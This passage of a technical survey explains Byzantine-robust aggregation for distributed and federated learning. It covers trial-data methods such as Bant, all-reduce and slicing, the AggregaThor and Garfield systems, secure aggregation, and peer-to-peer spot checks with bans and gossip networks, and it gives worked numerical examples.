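Molodtsov and colleagues tested the method on heart recordings from five hospitals. The model had to detect several disorders, including atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The trial set was 100 recordings from a separate public collection. The table gives the F1 score for atrial fibrillation. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect model scores 1. Zeno and FLTrust are earlier methods that also use data held by the server.

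| | No attack | Random updates, 3 of 5 Byzantine | Reversed gradient, 4 of 5 | Small coordinated error, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Most hospitals were Byzantine in the two middle columns, so no method that only compares updates could guarantee a good result there. Zeno and FLTrust also failed there, even though they use trusted data. Molodtsov and colleagues say that Zeno still depends on the number of Byzantine participants and that FLTrust still relies on an honest majority. They also report that Zeno's convergence proof mistakenly treats the new weights as independent of the trial data used to choose them.

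Bant's guarantee depends on how well the trial set represents the honest participants. For convex losses, the bound on the remaining squared gradient includes one term that shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of trial examples and another that reflects differences between participants' data. Collecting more trial examples doesn't reduce the second term. Molodtsov and colleagues criticise earlier methods for requiring a sample that represents every device's data. Their method assumes less, but the server still needs data similar to the participants'.

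A second version, AutoBant, covers non-convex losses by searching for the weights that minimise the trial loss. The proof assumes that the search finds these weights exactly, but in practice it left small weights on Byzantine participants. When three of the five hospitals trained on wrong labels, AutoBant's F1 score was 0.28, compared with 0.78 for Bant.

Trial data also require more computation. With 100 participants and 500 trial images, the server has to perform 50,000 image evaluations per round, equal to the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set. The attacks in these tests did not target the trial set. An attacker who knew roughly what it contained could send updates that improve the model on those examples while damaging it on cases they don't cover, such as a disorder missing from the 100 recordings.

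## Why the updates must be brought together

The rules described so far run on a server that has every participant's update. A plain average doesn't need such a server. Most distributed training systems have the machines compute it among themselves, according to *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021). Replacing the average with a robust rule therefore changes how the machines communicate as well as what they compute.

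### Adding in parts and ranking in parts

Suppose machine A receives three of the seven updates (0.8, 0.9 and 1.0) and machine B receives the other four (1.0, 1.3, 10 and 10). Machine A reports a sum of 2.7 from three participants, and machine B reports a sum of 22.3 from four. These reports are enough to compute the average of all seven, 25/7, so neither machine has to pass on individual updates.

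Medians don't combine like this. Machine A's median is 0.9 and machine B's is 5.65, while the median of all seven numbers is 1.0. If machine B had received four updates of 5.65, neither machine's median would have changed, but the overall median would have been 5.65. No formula can compute the overall median from 0.9 and 5.65 alone, because it would have to return 1.0 in one case and 5.65 in the other. The trimmed mean has the same problem, because whether a value is among the f̂ largest depends on values that other machines hold.

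Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, so both updates in a pair must be available in the same place. The simpler rule it replaced needed only the average of the updates and each update's distance from that average. Switching to pairwise distances protected the rule against two colluders, but it also meant the rule could no longer be computed from sums.

### How all-reduce works

In all-reduce, participants jointly compute a sum or average, and each receives the result. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains the ring version using an example with three participants whose updates have three entries each.

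| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 5 | 2 | −10 |
| Participant 2 | 8 | −4 | 7 |
| Participant 3 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Sum | 22 | 1 | 5 |

Each participant sends only to the next one in the ring, and participant 3 sends to participant 1.

1. Participant 3 sends its entry 3, which is 8, to participant 1. Participant 1 adds its own −10 and sends −2 to participant 2, who adds 7 and now has the finished sum, 5. The other two entries go round at the same time from different starting points, so participant 3 ends up with the 22 and participant 1 with the 1.
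2. The finished sums go round the ring until everyone has all three. Each participant divides them by three and updates its own copy of the model.

With n participants, each update has n pieces, and each participant sends 2(n − 1) pieces. This adds up to just under twice the size of one update, however many participants there are.

The ring does not protect against false updates. If participant 1 changes its −10 to −200, participant 2 receives −192 instead of −2. Participant 2 can't tell from this number which of the other two is responsible, and the final sum for that entry is −185.

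### Traffic for a billion parameters

Lee and colleagues say that the gradients of modern neural networks typically have more than 2³⁰ entries, or slightly over a billion. Suppose 64 participants train a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each, so each update is 2 GB. A server that collects the updates receives 128 GB per round. With ring all-reduce, each participant sends 2 · 2 · 63/64 GB, or about 3.9 GB, and receives the same amount. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, receiving 128 GB takes at least 102 seconds, while receiving 3.9 GB takes about three.

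A server that only averages also receives 128 GB, but it can add each update to a running total and then delete it. Krum requires the server to compare 2,016 pairs of updates, which means squaring and adding about two trillion differences. The server also has to keep the updates until it has finished, or fetch them again piece by piece.

### Splitting the work by parameter

In the bachelor's thesis *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models*, Donev (2025) says that rules such as Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean require someone to collect all the updates in one place. That is too strong as a general claim, but existing rules don't work unmodified in the network Donev studied. Participants there send each of their three neighbours a different third of their model, so nobody sees a whole update.

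Different machines can compute the trimmed mean for different parameters, as in the earlier test with 20 servers. Butterfly all-reduce, the starting point for Gorbunov and colleagues, already divides the work this way. Each of the n participants cuts its update into n slices, keeps one, and sends each of the others to a different participant. Each participant then combines the n versions of one slice and sends the result to all the others. Participants normally average the versions, but they can take a trimmed mean instead because they have the individual values.

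In the example with three participants and f̂ = 1, participant 3 would receive −10, 7 and 8 for entry 3 and return 7. If participant 1 sent −200 instead of −10, the result would still be 7.

With 64 participants, a slice contains about 15.6 million parameters and is 31 MB. Each participant sends 63 slices of its own update and later 63 copies of its finished slice, again about 3.9 GB in total, so trimming requires no more traffic than ring all-reduce.

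Krum also works with slices, because a squared distance is a sum over parameters. The updates of participants 1 and 2 in the table differ by 3, 6 and 17, so the three slice holders would report 9, 36 and 289, which add up to a squared distance of 334. With 64 participants, each slice holder computes its part of all 2,016 distances and sends everyone about 8 kB of results. Everyone can then work out which update Krum selects, and the slice holders send out their parts of that update. Bulyan can use both methods, one for each of its stages.

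No machine needs all the updates, but if the rule sorts or compares the values directly, some machine must still receive all n values of each parameter. That machine can return any result. If five of the 64 participants are Byzantine, they control five slices containing 78 million parameters, even if everyone else trims correctly. Slicing removes the bottleneck but increases the number of machines that others must trust or check.

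### AggregaThor

*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the first systems to run robust rules on a real cluster. The system extends TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, and has a single server that aggregates with Multi-Krum or Bulyan.

TensorFlow let any machine in the cluster run code on any other, so a Byzantine participant could have overwritten the model's weights without sending an update. A robust rule alone would not have prevented this, so Damaskinos and colleagues changed the server's software to refuse such commands.

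AggregaThor measured the slowdown without any attack, using 19 participants, f̂ = 4 and a CIFAR-10 network with 1.75 million parameters. Unmodified TensorFlow took 3 minutes and 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. Multi-Krum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer, or about 3:45 and 4:30. The AggregaThor system was already 7% slower than TensorFlow with plain averaging, so the aggregation rules caused only part of the delay.

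Aggregation took up 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum and 52% with Bulyan. Damaskinos and colleagues expect these shares to fall for larger models, whose gradients take longer to compute. Traffic was hardly a problem in this test, because each update was only about 7 MB and the server received roughly 130 MB per round, a thousandth of the 128 GB above.

In another test, the network lost 10% of its data packets. TensorFlow normally resends lost packets and slows down when there are many. AggregaThor let eight participants use a faster protocol that doesn't resend them, and relied on the robust rule to handle the damaged updates. It reached 30% accuracy more than six times as fast as TensorFlow. However, every unreliable connection counts towards the assumed bound. Eight is the most that Multi-Krum's condition allows with 19 participants, so this set-up couldn't also tolerate an actual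 attacker.

### Garfield

*Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) later presented a library for both TensorFlow and PyTorch. It supports a single trusted server, several servers of which some may be Byzantine, and a network with no server. The table shows how much slower each arrangement was than the unmodified framework, over several models and without an attack.

| | On ordinary processors | On graphics processors |
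|---|---|---|
| One trusted server | 69% to 492% | 5% to 219% |
| Several servers | 88% to 544% | 14% to 292% |
| No server | 161% to 1,135% | 24% to 429% |

The paper also labels the last pair of ranges with the name of the single-server arrangement, but the context suggests that they belong to the network without a server.

Communication accounted for more than 75% of the overhead, and robust aggregation for less than 11%. A system that copied the server only to protect against crashes was slower than the one with a single trusted server and a robust rule. Contacting additional machines therefore took more time than filtering the updates.

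Without a server, every participant in Garfield collects whole updates from the others and aggregates them itself, so the number of messages grows in proportion to n². If all 64 participants in the earlier example sent their updates to all the others, each would receive 126 GB, almost as much as a server would, and the network would carry about 8 TB in one exchange. Garfield also has participants exchange their models after each step, which doubles the traffic. Slicing avoids the need to send every update in full to every participant.

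The exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Garfield was faster than AggregaThor with the same arrangement, which Guerraoui and colleagues attribute partly to a newer version of TensorFlow. Garfield's largest model had 129 million parameters. Later work has tried to spread the aggregation over many machines, but RandEigen, published in 2025, still assumes that the server running the aggregation is honest.

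### Depending on one server

Damaskinos and colleagues, like Blanchard and colleagues before them, assume a reliable server. If the server fails, training stops. An attacker who controls it can send out any weights, whichever aggregation rule the server is supposed to run.

They suggest replicating a server that its owner doesn't trust. Every copy receives the same updates and applies the same rule, so all honest copies compute the same model. The participants use the model that two thirds of the copies send them. Garfield's servers instead combine their models with a robust rule. It needs at least 3s + 1 servers to withstand s Byzantine ones, or four to withstand one. With four servers, 64 participants and a billion parameters, each participant would send 8 GB per round, and the servers would receive 512 GB in total. Guerraoui and colleagues put the additional overhead of protecting against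 Byzantine servers at 53%, compared with a single trusted server.

Replication helps only if the copies are unlikely to fail together. It doesn't protect participants from a dishonest operator who controls all the copies. In *Giskard*, Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) also point out that whoever runs the server chooses the training objective and the aggregation rule.

### Hiding individual updates

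Anyone who can see individual updates can also learn something about the participants' data. Touat and colleagues cite attacks that detect whether a particular record was in the training data, and others that reconstruct training examples from gradients. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that prevent this by revealing only the sum of the updates.

One way to do this is secret sharing. Suppose two participants hold the numbers 8 and 9. Each chooses a random straight line whose value at x = 0 is its number, for example 8 + 3x and 9 − 5x. Machine A receives the values at x = 1, which are 11 and 4, and machine B receives the values at x = 2, which are 14 and −1. Machine A adds its values to get 15, and machine B gets 13. The line through these points has the value 17 at x = 0, the sum of 8 and 9, although neither machine received either number. Real systems replace each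 value with its remainder after division by a large prime, so that a single value reveals nothing about the original number.

In the seven-number example, secure aggregation would show the server only the total, 25. Seven honest updates of about 3.6 would give the same total, so the server has no basis for rejecting any update. *FORTA* (2025) describes this as a fundamental conflict, because the server must see the updates to filter them, but privacy requires hiding them. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) adds that most robust rules were designed without considering privacy and assume access to nearly raw updates.

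Participants could instead add random noise to their updates before sending them. The server could then compare the noisy updates, but the noise increases the variance of the honest ones, which lets colluders shift the result further.

### Computing distances without seeing the updates

Krum selects an update using only the distances between updates, and machines can compute these from secret shares. In the example with 8 and 9, each machine subtracts one of its values from the other and squares the result. Machine A gets 7² = 49 and machine B gets 15² = 225. Squaring a line gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine, so a third machine is needed. At x = 3, it receives 17 and −6 and gets 23² = 529. The parabola through these three points equals 1 at x = 0, which is the squared distance between 8 and 9.

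*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) builds on this method. The participants hold shares of one another's updates. They add a random polynomial that is zero at x = 0 to their shares of each squared distance, then send the results to the server. The polynomial leaves the distance unchanged and hides everything else. Two earlier schemes, BREA and ByzSecAgg, also reveal the distances to the server, which uses them to run Multi-Krum. Egger and Bitar add nearest-neighbour mixing, so their server also learns the distances between the mixed updates.

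The distances show whose updates are similar, and therefore who probably has similar data. If the model had a single weight, the distances and the final result would narrow the updates down to two mirror-image possibilities, though with a billion weights they leave far more possibilities open.

If b participants are Byzantine and up to z participants pool what they have seen, the scheme needs more than 3b and more than 2(z + b) participants in total. With 64 participants, ten of them Byzantine, privacy holds against groups of up to 21. The server must not collude with any participant.

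The scheme also requires each participant to send an amount of data proportional to dn², where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of participants. For 64 participants and a billion parameters, this is on the order of 8 TB instead of 2 GB, ignoring constants. Egger and Bitar therefore combine it with zero-order methods, which estimate gradients from changes in the loss and need far less communication.

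The numbers also become longer. These schemes calculate with whole numbers below a fixed limit, and *FORTA* points out that a low limit risks errors while a high one increases overhead. Egger and Bitar set the limit to at least 2d(n − b)²μ², where μ is the number of rounding levels for each entry. With a billion parameters, ten Byzantine participants out of 64 and 256 levels, each number needs 59 bits instead of 16.

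### Votes and counts

If everyone's contribution to a sum is limited beforehand, the sum can be robust, and the participants can compute it without bringing the original values together.

BRACE, a method by Fang and colleagues, reduces each entry of an update to its sign, +1 or −1. The participants add the signs by ring all-reduce, and the result for each entry is +1 if the sum exceeds a threshold λ and −1 otherwise. Changing an entry from −10 to −200 has no effect, because the sign is the same. With a billion parameters and 64 participants, each participant sends about 2.1 GB, roughly half as much as in ordinary ring all-reduce.

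With a hundred participants, 20 of them malicious, BRACE's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 24% without an attack and between 24% and 26% under eight attacks. The trimmed mean's error rate reached 53% and Krum's 62% under the most damaging attack for each. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, BRACE withstood up to 40% malicious participants but failed at 45%.

These tests covered only attackers who change their updates before the exchange and then follow the procedure. A participant who adds −1,000 to a partial sum during the exchange would have the same effect as a thousand negative votes. Fang and colleagues leave it to a separate system to prevent this by checking each participant's work. The threshold also treats positive and negative signs differently. With λ = 5, the value in their tests, 52 positive signs and 48 negative ones add up to 4, which is below the threshold, so the result is −1 even though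 most of the signs are positive.

Giskard, Touat and colleagues' system, finds an approximate median by counting. For each parameter, participants receive a threshold and answer 1 if their value is at or below it and 0 otherwise. The total shows whether the median lies above or below the threshold, and the next threshold halves the remaining range.

Suppose the seven numbers are known to lie between −16 and 16. The first threshold is 0, and no value is at or below it, so the median is higher. The next threshold is 8, and five of the seven values are at or below it, so the median is at most 8. After nine questions, the range is 0.94 to 1.0, and the search returns 0.97, close to the true median of 1.0. A Byzantine participant can lie differently each time, but it can change each count by at most one.

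The participants' answers are secret too. Each participant splits its answer into shares for a small, randomly chosen committee, which checks that the answer is 0 or 1 without learning which. The committees pass their totals up a tree, and the top committee adds random noise before revealing the count. The values of a parameter are therefore never brought together on any one machine, even in encrypted form.

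Without the noise, and with ten Byzantine participants out of a hundred, the squared error is at most 4.5 times the honest variance, plus a small term for the limited precision. This is slightly better than the earlier bound of 5.1 for the exact median. But Giskard works only if fewer than a quarter of the participants are Byzantine, compared with half for an ordinary median, because every committee needs a large honest majority. The noise lowers this limit further.

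Touat and colleagues designed Giskard for networks of at least 10,000 participants and tested it on networks of up to a million. Its busiest participant communicated almost a thousand times less than the busiest participant in the closest comparable system. However, each question in Giskard's search needs a new round of communication through the whole tree, so searching to a precision of 16 bits takes 16 rounds for each training step.

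## Training without a server: clipping and spot checks among peers

When participants divide the aggregation among themselves, any of them can return a false result for their part. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, the participants, called peers, check one another's work and ban those who cheat. The protocol doesn't have to catch every false update immediately, because a robust rule limits the damage an attacker can do in each round and random checks limit the number of rounds in which this can happen.

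### Centred clipping

The robust rule is centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced. It starts from a guess v at the honest mean and looks at the difference between each update and v. If a difference is longer than a chosen radius τ, the rule shortens it to length τ. It then adds the average of the differences to v:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Whoever applies the rule can repeat this until v stops changing, or start from the previous round's output and stop after one step.

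In the seven-number example with two false 10s, let v start at 1.0 and τ be 0.5. The honest differences add up to zero, and the rule shortens the two false differences from 9 to 0.5 each. The new v is 1.0 + 1/7, or about 1.14, and further steps bring it to 1.2. The colluders would get the same result by sending 10,000. With τ = 0.1, repeated steps lead to 1.05, near the median of 1.0. With τ = 100, the rule shortens nothing and gives the plain average, 3.57. The result is close to the geometric median when τ is small and close to the average when τ is large.

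The rule's error bound includes a term for the error of the initial guess. Each step multiplies this term by 9.7δ, where δ is the share of participants who are Byzantine. If δ is 1%, each step removes about 90% of the term. If δ is 10%, the most the proof allows, each step removes only 3%, so halving the term takes 23 steps.

Centred clipping does not take f̂ as an input, but its proof sets the clipping radius τ roughly in proportion to σ/√δ, where δ is the Byzantine share and σ measures the typical distance between honest updates. Anyone who follows the proof to choose τ must therefore assume values for both δ and σ.

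It is less clear how many steps the rule needs in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three and five steps on CIFAR-10. They found that the final accuracy was stable and made one step the default. Gorbunov and colleagues used a different network and found that stopping early reduced the final accuracy. With τ = 1 and no attack, their version needed up to 50 steps to settle.

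A single clipping step is only a sum of clipped differences, so Karimireddy and colleagues describe it as compatible with secure aggregation. But if no one else can see the updates, each participant has to clip its own difference, and a Byzantine participant would not do so without some further check.

### One round of the protocol

The protocol relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so a peer that publishes a hash commits to the data before revealing it.

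Peers also use hashes to draw random numbers together. Each peer chooses a random string, publishes the string's hash, and reveals the string once all the hashes are public. The peers then combine the strings into one number. Nobody can change their string after seeing the others, and the peers can ban anyone who refuses to reveal theirs.

A round of training proceeds as follows:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch of examples determined by a public random seed. It cuts the gradient into n slices and publishes a hash of each.
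2. It sends each slice to the peer responsible for that part of the model. The responsible peer checks the slices against their hashes, combines them by centred clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
3. The peers draw a random number, which gives them a random direction z.
4. For each slice, every peer publishes the inner product of z and its own shortened difference from the result. The n numbers for a slice must add up to zero.
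5. The peers update their weights. The random number also selects m validators and m other peers for them to check. Each validator recomputes one peer's gradient from the round just finished instead of computing a new gradient of its own.

The test in step 4 works because centred clipping stops changing v exactly when the shortened differences add up to zero. In the example with τ = 0.5 and a result of 1.2, the honest differences are −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1, and the two false ones are 0.5 each, so the sum is zero. If the responsible peer returned 1.5 instead, the sum would be −1.2.

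A real slice contains millions of parameters, and sending all the differences to everyone would defeat the purpose of slicing. The random direction z reduces each difference to one number. A false result could still pass if the error in the sum were exactly perpendicular to z, but this has zero probability if z is truly random. The responsible peer can't arrange it, because it has to publish the hash of its result before anyone knows z.

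Colluders can try to hide a false result by misreporting their numbers so that the total is zero. An honest responsible peer would notice, because it has everyone's slices and can calculate the correct numbers, but a Byzantine one would not report it. The validators can detect the misreporting, because recomputing a colluder's gradient also reveals what number it should have published. The peers then ban the colluder and the responsible peer who covered for it.

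As a further safeguard against false results, each peer publishes how far its slice lies from the result. If more than half of these distances exceed a set limit, all peers check the aggregation of that slice.

### Accusations and bans

A validator may be Byzantine and accuse an honest peer. When a validator makes an accusation, all the other peers recompute the disputed gradient and compare it with the published hashes. They ban the accused if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false. Every accusation therefore removes at least one Byzantine peer, so Byzantine peers can't use false accusations to delay training indefinitely.

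Some violations are visible to only one peer. For example, a Byzantine peer might send its slices to everyone except one victim, who couldn't prove that anything was missing. The protocol lets the victim remove the offender, but the victim must leave too. Byzantine peers can use the same procedure against honest ones, but each use removes one peer of each kind, which lowers the Byzantine share as long as Byzantine peers are in the minority. With seven Byzantine peers out of 16, one use would lower their share from 43.8% to 42.9%.

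A Byzantine validator can also approve a colluder without checking anything. With 16 peers, seven of them Byzantine, and two validators per round, a given Byzantine peer has a 12.5% chance of being selected for a check each round. Its validator has a 60% chance of being honest, so an attack has a 7.5% chance of being discovered in that round. The chance of attacking for 50 consecutive rounds without being discovered is about 2%, and in practice it would be lower because each ban makes the remaining checks more likely to catch an attacker.

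A peer that attacks less often runs less risk of discovery but also does less damage. The number of attacks it can expect to carry out before discovery depends on the chance of a check, not on how it spaces them. The aggregation rules described earlier do not limit attacks in this way, because they let a participant who sent a false update try again in every later round.

### Traffic and proven speed

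Each peer sends and receives on the order of d + n² data, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of peers. The d term comes from the slices, as in ordinary all-reduce, and the n² term comes from the hashes and other small numbers that every peer publishes.

With 64 peers and a billion parameters, the slices come to about 3.9 GB per peer. Publishing one value for every pair of peers adds 4,096 values, or about 130 kB at 32 bytes each. This addition is tiny even with several kinds of value and some repeated forwarding. With 10,000 peers, however, the published values come to about 3.2 GB, so the method suits large models better than very large groups of peers.

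The main computational cost is that validators don't contribute a gradient. Two validators among 16 peers use one eighth of the computing power.

The bans also improve the proven speed of training. To reduce the gradient's length to ε on a non-convex loss, Gorbunov and colleagues need a number of rounds of order

LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²)

Here L limits how fast the gradient can change, Δ₀ is the excess loss at the start, σ² is the noise in one gradient and δ is the share of peers that are Byzantine at the start. When ε is small enough, the middle term dominates, and it is the same as in training without Byzantine peers. In the earlier bound for centred clipping with momentum, the Byzantine share also multiplied a term that grows as 1/ε⁴.

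The advantage appears only at high accuracy. If the Byzantine share and the number of validators stay fixed, the squared gradient at which the middle term becomes the largest shrinks in proportion to 1/n³.

Gorbunov and colleagues also prove a version in which n replaces n² in the last term, a hundredfold improvement in that term for a hundred peers. They acknowledge that this version makes an unrealistic assumption, that everyone knows exactly how many Byzantine peers attack in each round, which would help the peers choose the radius τ. The rule's definition therefore no longer includes an assumed bound on the number of dishonest peers, but a good guess at that number still helps in choosing τ and speeds up training.

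### What the peers must have in common

The protocol requires every peer to have access to all the training data, because otherwise a validator couldn't recompute another peer's gradient. It therefore suits groups who pool their computers to train on a public data set. The hospitals in the earlier example couldn't use it without showing one another their patients' records. Sharing the data also removes the problem of honest participants with unusual data, since everyone draws examples from the same collection.

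Fewer than half of the peers may be Byzantine, and the set of Byzantine peers must not grow during training. Recipients forward the signed messages they receive, which exposes any peer who sends different messages to different recipients. The protocol can therefore aim for a limit of one half, whereas peers without signatures can tolerate only a third. The single-round guarantee for centred clipping covers only up to 10% Byzantine peers, so resistance to a large minority depends heavily on the bans.

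Comparing hashes works only if honest machines get exactly the same result from the same calculation, because changing one bit of the gradient changes the hash completely. Different graphics processors can round numbers differently, so honest peers with mixed hardware might fail the check. The language-model tests below used machines with the same type of processor.

### Tests with almost half the peers attacking

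Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol on CIFAR-10 and on ALBERT-large, a language model that they trained on text from the WikiText-103 collection.

| | CIFAR-10 | ALBERT-large | ALBERT-large, larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Byzantine peers | 7 | 7 | 31 |
| Validators per round | 1 or 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Start of the attack | round 1,000 or 10,000 | round 1,000 or 5,000 | round 1,000 or 5,000 |

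On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier that reached 93.5% accuracy in normal training. Each peer used batches of eight images. They tried a clipping radius of τ = 10, which left almost all gradients unchanged, and τ = 1, which shortened nearly half of them. Without an attack, the final accuracy was 0.1% better than plain averaging with τ = 10 and 0.6% worse with τ = 1.

The Byzantine peers behaved honestly until the attack began and then attacked in every round. In some attacks, they sent reversed gradients or a common random direction, multiplied by 1,000 in both cases. In others, they swapped labels, sent gradients from 1,000 rounds earlier, or used one of the two attacks from 2019 that stay close to the honest updates. The honest peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 rounds.

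With τ = 1, one validator was enough against every attack except the small coordinated error from *A Little Is Enough*. With two validators, the model recovered from that attack too. Training with the larger radius was more vulnerable to very large gradients but less vulnerable to the small coordinated error. This fits the earlier finding that rules close to the median can magnify a small push in one direction.

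In further tests, one validator was enough with either clipping radius when the Byzantine peers attacked only once every ten rounds, and also when only three of the 16 peers were Byzantine.

The protocol did much better than centred clipping on a trusted server and the two medians, which failed under most of the attacks. The coordinate-wise median failed to train the model even without an attack. The comparison isn't quite even, because none of those methods could ban anyone and the attackers made up 44% of the group. It mainly shows how much the protocol's checks add.

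ALBERT-large gave similar results. Without attackers, clipping increased the loss by at most 1.3%. Attacks sometimes raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than if training had restarted. In the group of 64, the peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 rounds, and the loss returned to its normal training curve after about 150 rounds.

Even on an ordinary processor, clipping took less than 3% of a round of about 28.6 seconds, or less than 4% during an attack. Communication took most of the time, although Gorbunov and colleagues had chosen ALBERT partly because it reuses weights across layers, which leaves less to send.

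These tests leave out the hardest case, the attack that required a second validator on CIFAR-10. Gorbunov and colleagues did not run this or any other 2019 attack on ALBERT because the colluders would have needed an extra exchange in every round. They also ran each of the two attacks on the larger group only once.

### Admitting unknown peers

The basic protocol can remove peers but not add them. If newcomers could join freely, a banned attacker could return under a new name or create enough identities to form a majority. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore suggest having newcomers do training work and discarding the results until they have earned trust.

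A new peer computes gradients like everyone else and posts their hashes to a public record. The others check these gradients but don't aggregate them. During probation, the newcomer can't aggregate slices or act as a validator. It becomes trusted after randomly chosen validators have approved T of its entries, and a single missing or false entry leads to a ban, even later on. There can be at most half as many newcomers on probation as trusted peers, so a crowd of fake identities can't use up all the checks.

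Suppose an attacker has one graphics processor and uses it for identity A with probability p and for identity B otherwise. An identity passes a check only if the attacker did its work in that round, so the expected number of trusted identities is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

This reaches its maximum of one when p is 0 or 1. With T = 10 and an even split, it falls to about 0.002. The attacker therefore does best to support one identity honestly. This ties influence to computing power, so the assumption of an honest majority rests on something harder to forge than identities.

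A banned attacker can come back only after another probation. With 100 trusted peers, 10 of them Byzantine, one check per round and T = 10, the probation lasts about 1,100 rounds on average. In the tests, a probation lasting a tenth of training was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery from an attack. If that holds elsewhere, the model has time to recover and make progress before the attacker returns.

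Gorbunov and colleagues call this procedure a heuristic and do not prove that training with it converges. The attackers must also have slightly less than half of the total computing power, because Byzantine validators can approve one another without doing the work and use the time they save to support more identities.

### Networks in which peers hear only their neighbours

The protocol assumes that any peer can reach any other. Sensors with short-range radios can't, and He, Karimireddy and Jaggi study networks where this assumption doesn't hold.

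If all participants can communicate with each other, one solution is to give every honest participant identical copies of all the updates. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) cites *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2021) as one of the methods that do this with secure broadcasts. This requires sending a lot of data, as in Garfield's network without a server, and forwarding every update adds more copies. Gorbunov and colleagues avoid this by broadcasting only hashes and single numbers.

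In a gossip network, each participant exchanges models only with its neighbours and replaces its own model with a weighted average of what it has and what it receives. Information spreads over several rounds. ClippedGossip, the method that He and colleagues propose, applies clipping to this average, with each participant's own model as the centre:

new xᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ))

Wᵢⱼ is the weight that participant i gives to j, and the weights add up to 1. "Clip" shortens any difference longer than τᵢ to τᵢ. Suppose a participant has the value 1.0, its three neighbours send 0.8, 1.3 and 10, and all four values have equal weight. Plain averaging gives about 3.28, while clipping with τᵢ = 0.5 gives 1.15.

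The number of Byzantine participants in the whole network no longer says much. One that is connected to everybody can influence everybody, and it can send each neighbour a different model. A thousand that are connected to hardly anyone may do little harm. He and colleagues therefore use two other quantities:

- δ_max is the largest total weight that any honest participant gives to its Byzantine neighbours.
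- The spectral gap γ measures how fast honest participants would approach agreement on their own. Each round of averaging reduces their distance from the common mean by at least a fraction γ.

If every honest participant is connected to every other with equal weights, γ is 1. In a ring of ten where each participant averages equally with its two neighbours, γ is about 0.13. In a ring of a hundred, it is about 0.0013, because information takes many rounds to reach the other side.

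He and colleagues prove that one round of ClippedGossip multiplies the honest participants' typical distance from their previous mean by at most

1 − γ + c · √δ_max

for some constant c. The guarantee therefore requires √δ_max to be smaller than γ/c. For the whole of training, the remaining squared gradient is of order δ_max · G²/γ², where G² again limits the differences caused by participants' data. Halving the spectral gap thus quadruples the bound. In simulations of reaching agreement, the error of ClippedGossip grew almost in proportion to δ_max/γ². The trimmed mean and the median had large errors even in well-connected networks with little Byzantine weight.

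### A bottleneck can help a single attacker

When participants are poorly connected, even a small Byzantine minority can be impossible to withstand. In an example from He and colleagues, participants form two groups, A and B. The members of each group are all connected to one another, but only one link joins the groups, and one Byzantine participant has a link to each group.

All members of A hold 0. In one situation, all members of B also hold 0, and the Byzantine participant pretends to connect A to another group whose members hold 1. In the other, the members of B hold 1, and the Byzantine participant pretends to connect A to a group whose members hold 0. Both times, A sees one neighbouring group with 0s and one with 1s, so it can't tell the situations apart. The correct average is 0 in the first situation and 0.5 in the second, so A's answer must be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

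With 50 participants in each group, the attacker is one of 101 participants and controls two of 2,453 links. A server that received one number from each registered participant could easily tolerate one false number. The attack works because members of group A can't verify who is on the other side of the bottleneck.

### A limit based on connectivity

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, look for the exact point at which such networks fail. They object that ClippedGossip relies on information participants can't obtain, and that earlier guarantees become too weak in large or sparsely connected networks.

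They let b be the largest total weight of Byzantine links at any honest participant. The other quantity is the algebraic connectivity μ of the honest network, the smallest value that

Σ wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

can take when honest participants hold numbers that are not all equal. The upper sum covers the honest links and the lower one covers the honest participants. A small μ means that large groups can disagree while few links show any difference. In the example of two groups, assigning 1 to one and −1 to the other gives 4/100, so μ is at most 0.04.

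Their method combines the differences between a participant's model and its neighbours' models. Each participant applies a robust version of a weighted sum to these differences and moves part of the way. Let ρ measure the error of that robust sum, much as κ does for a rule on a server. If η is the size of the move and is small enough, the honest participants' mean squared distance from their original average falls to at most

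1 − η · (μ − 2ρb)

times its previous value. The method therefore makes guaranteed progress if μ > 2ρb.

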